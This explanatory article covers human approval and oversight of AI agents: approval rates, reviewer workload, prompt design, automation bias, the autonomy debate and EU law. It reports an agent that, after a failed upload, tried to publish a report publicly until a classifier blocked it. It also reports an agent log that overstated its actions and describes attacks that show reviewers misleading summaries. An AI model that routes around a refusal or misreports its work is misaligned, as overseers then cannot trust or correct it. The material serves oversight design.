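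### What users do in practice

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. A careful reviewer would do the same if only 3% of the requests were bad, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. It is less informative than users' settings, which have permission checks switched off from the start in a quarter of interactive sessions.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to supervising the run.

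That may be right for programmers, who can test code before they release it. It is less reassuring for an agent that publishes posts, because readers may see a false claim before anyone interrupts. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 12 people could describe having paid less attention to an AI system, but they often hadn't noticed it at the time. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped reviews when short of time. The paper therefore warns product designers against treating repeated clicks on "allow" as a sign that the user wants the agent to act alone.

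If an operator's reviewers caught only 13.6% of wrong refunds, the threshold in the earlier calculation would rise from $83 to about $368. An operator can measure its reviewers' catch rate as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a wrong request that the system will never carry out.

### How many requests can one reviewer examine?

The people in Yan's experiment who approved everything took 142 seconds to answer 18 prompts, or 7.9 seconds each. At that pace, a reviewer could answer about 456 requests an hour, while approving around 40% of the actions that should not go ahead.

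A real check takes longer because the reviewer has to open a record and compare it with the request. If *t* is the number of seconds per check and *u* is the share of the hour spent checking,

requests per hour = 3,600 × *u* / *t*.

A reviewer who spends two minutes on each request and loses a quarter of the hour to breaks and other work can check about 22 requests an hour (3,600 seconds × 0.75 / 120 seconds). An agent that makes 300 requests an hour would need 14 such reviewers. If one request in 50 is wrong, a reviewer has a 64% chance of seeing no wrong request in a given hour, which makes it hard to stay alert.

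Most operators don't have time to check every action, so they have to choose which ones need approval. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. Checking 1,000 actions at two minutes each would take more than 33 hours, but checking the eight irreversible ones would take 16 minutes. The estimate relies on Claude's classification of individual actions, nearly half of which were in software engineering. An agent that mostly sends emails to customers would have a far higher share of irreversible actions.

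*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating people between tasks and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from an approval. By that standard, a salesperson on commission should not approve an agent's claims about a product they sell.

### What makes an approval request informative

Many approval prompts show a command but not what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that 31 involved such prompts. One prompt asked permission to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. In about 80 other reports, the user had turned on automatic approval.

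Compare two requests from a shop's refund agent:

- "Allow `refund(order=4417, amount=180)`?"
- "Refund $180 to the customer of order 4417. The order record shows a payment of $108. Staff can cancel the refund for 30 minutes."

The second makes the swapped digits easy to spot. It states the effect, the evidence and the time left to undo it. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise suggests that prompts should show whether the user can recover from an action.

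The evidence shown to a reviewer should come from the order system instead of the agent's account, which may contain the same error. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), one study participant read in an agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two. An attacker could exploit this trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind's warning about attacks that show reviewers harmless-looking summaries.

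A clearer display does not always make people better at catching an agent's errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed one that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than with the old display. In an earlier test, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The samples were small, and participants were checking answers, which is harder than comparing two amounts.

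Reviewers may judge whole plans more critically than single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. Some of this difference may come from people rejecting a plan just to ask for changes. Reviewers can't take into account what the agent discovers after they approve a plan, so a consequential step may still need its own approval.

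A refusal has to cover any command that would produce the same result, because agents often look for another route. At Anthropic, when an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked it. A reviewer who refuses one command could easily overlook a later one with the same effect.

### Should any agent be fully autonomous?

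Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people grow as users give up control. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. Such an agent could get around any safeguard, including an approval step. They compared benefits and risks across values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and found no clear benefit that only full autonomy provides. They prefer agents that leave people some control.

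Their definition of full autonomy excludes some unsupervised agents. An agent that can only publish posts through one fixed tool writes no code, so it would not count as fully autonomous even if nobody ever reviewed its posts. That unreviewed agent is at the highest level on Feng's scale, and it can defame someone.

Mitchell and colleagues support their case with a false alarm in 1980, when American computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. The example is a good argument for human judgment when people have independent evidence, but a much weaker one when a reviewer sees only the agent's own summary.

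The main objection to limiting an agent's actions is that an agent that can't spend, publish, delete or run code can do little except advise. Requiring approval can have a similar effect, since an agent working overnight that stops for permission at 2 a.m. may do nothing until morning. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although teams that adopted it may already have been more productive. Anthropic also argues that requiring approval of every action would cause friction without necessarily improving safety.

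Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of full autonomy may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they describe two possible exceptions. One is an agent working in a closed environment where its actions can't affect the outside world. The other is an agent working with information so complex that human intervention makes the result worse.

Mirsky goes further, arguing that a good artificial teammate should sometimes disobey, as a guide dog does when it refuses an order to cross the road because a car is coming. An agent that refuses a mistaken instruction adds a check without needing more power. But Mirsky's examples also include a warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to remove explosives from a fire. Such a robot needs the ability to override its own limits, which is what Mitchell and colleagues want to prevent.

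The objection that approval makes an agent less useful is strong when every action needs approval, but weak when only a few consequential ones do. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding, but switches back to manual review when Claude comments on colleagues' work. He keeps most of auto mode's speed and still checks the comments his colleagues will see.

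### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. One exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

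These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

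Most posting, refund and trading agents fall outside the high-risk list. An agent that texts voters to influence how they vote would probably be on it, so from December 2027 its developer would have to make oversight possible, although a person would not have to approve every text.

Another European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already restricts some automated decisions. Article 22 covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. European regulators' guidance says that a token check by a person does not avoid the restriction. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, so a person who approves everything in a few seconds may not count.

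Trading rules rely more on supervision and automatic limits than on approval, because people can't approve orders at the speed of a market. EU rules require investment firms that trade by algorithm to monitor their orders in real time and to be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately. Like the American rule on broker checks, they don't require a person to approve each trade, and they don't impose these duties on a private investor who runs an agent at home.
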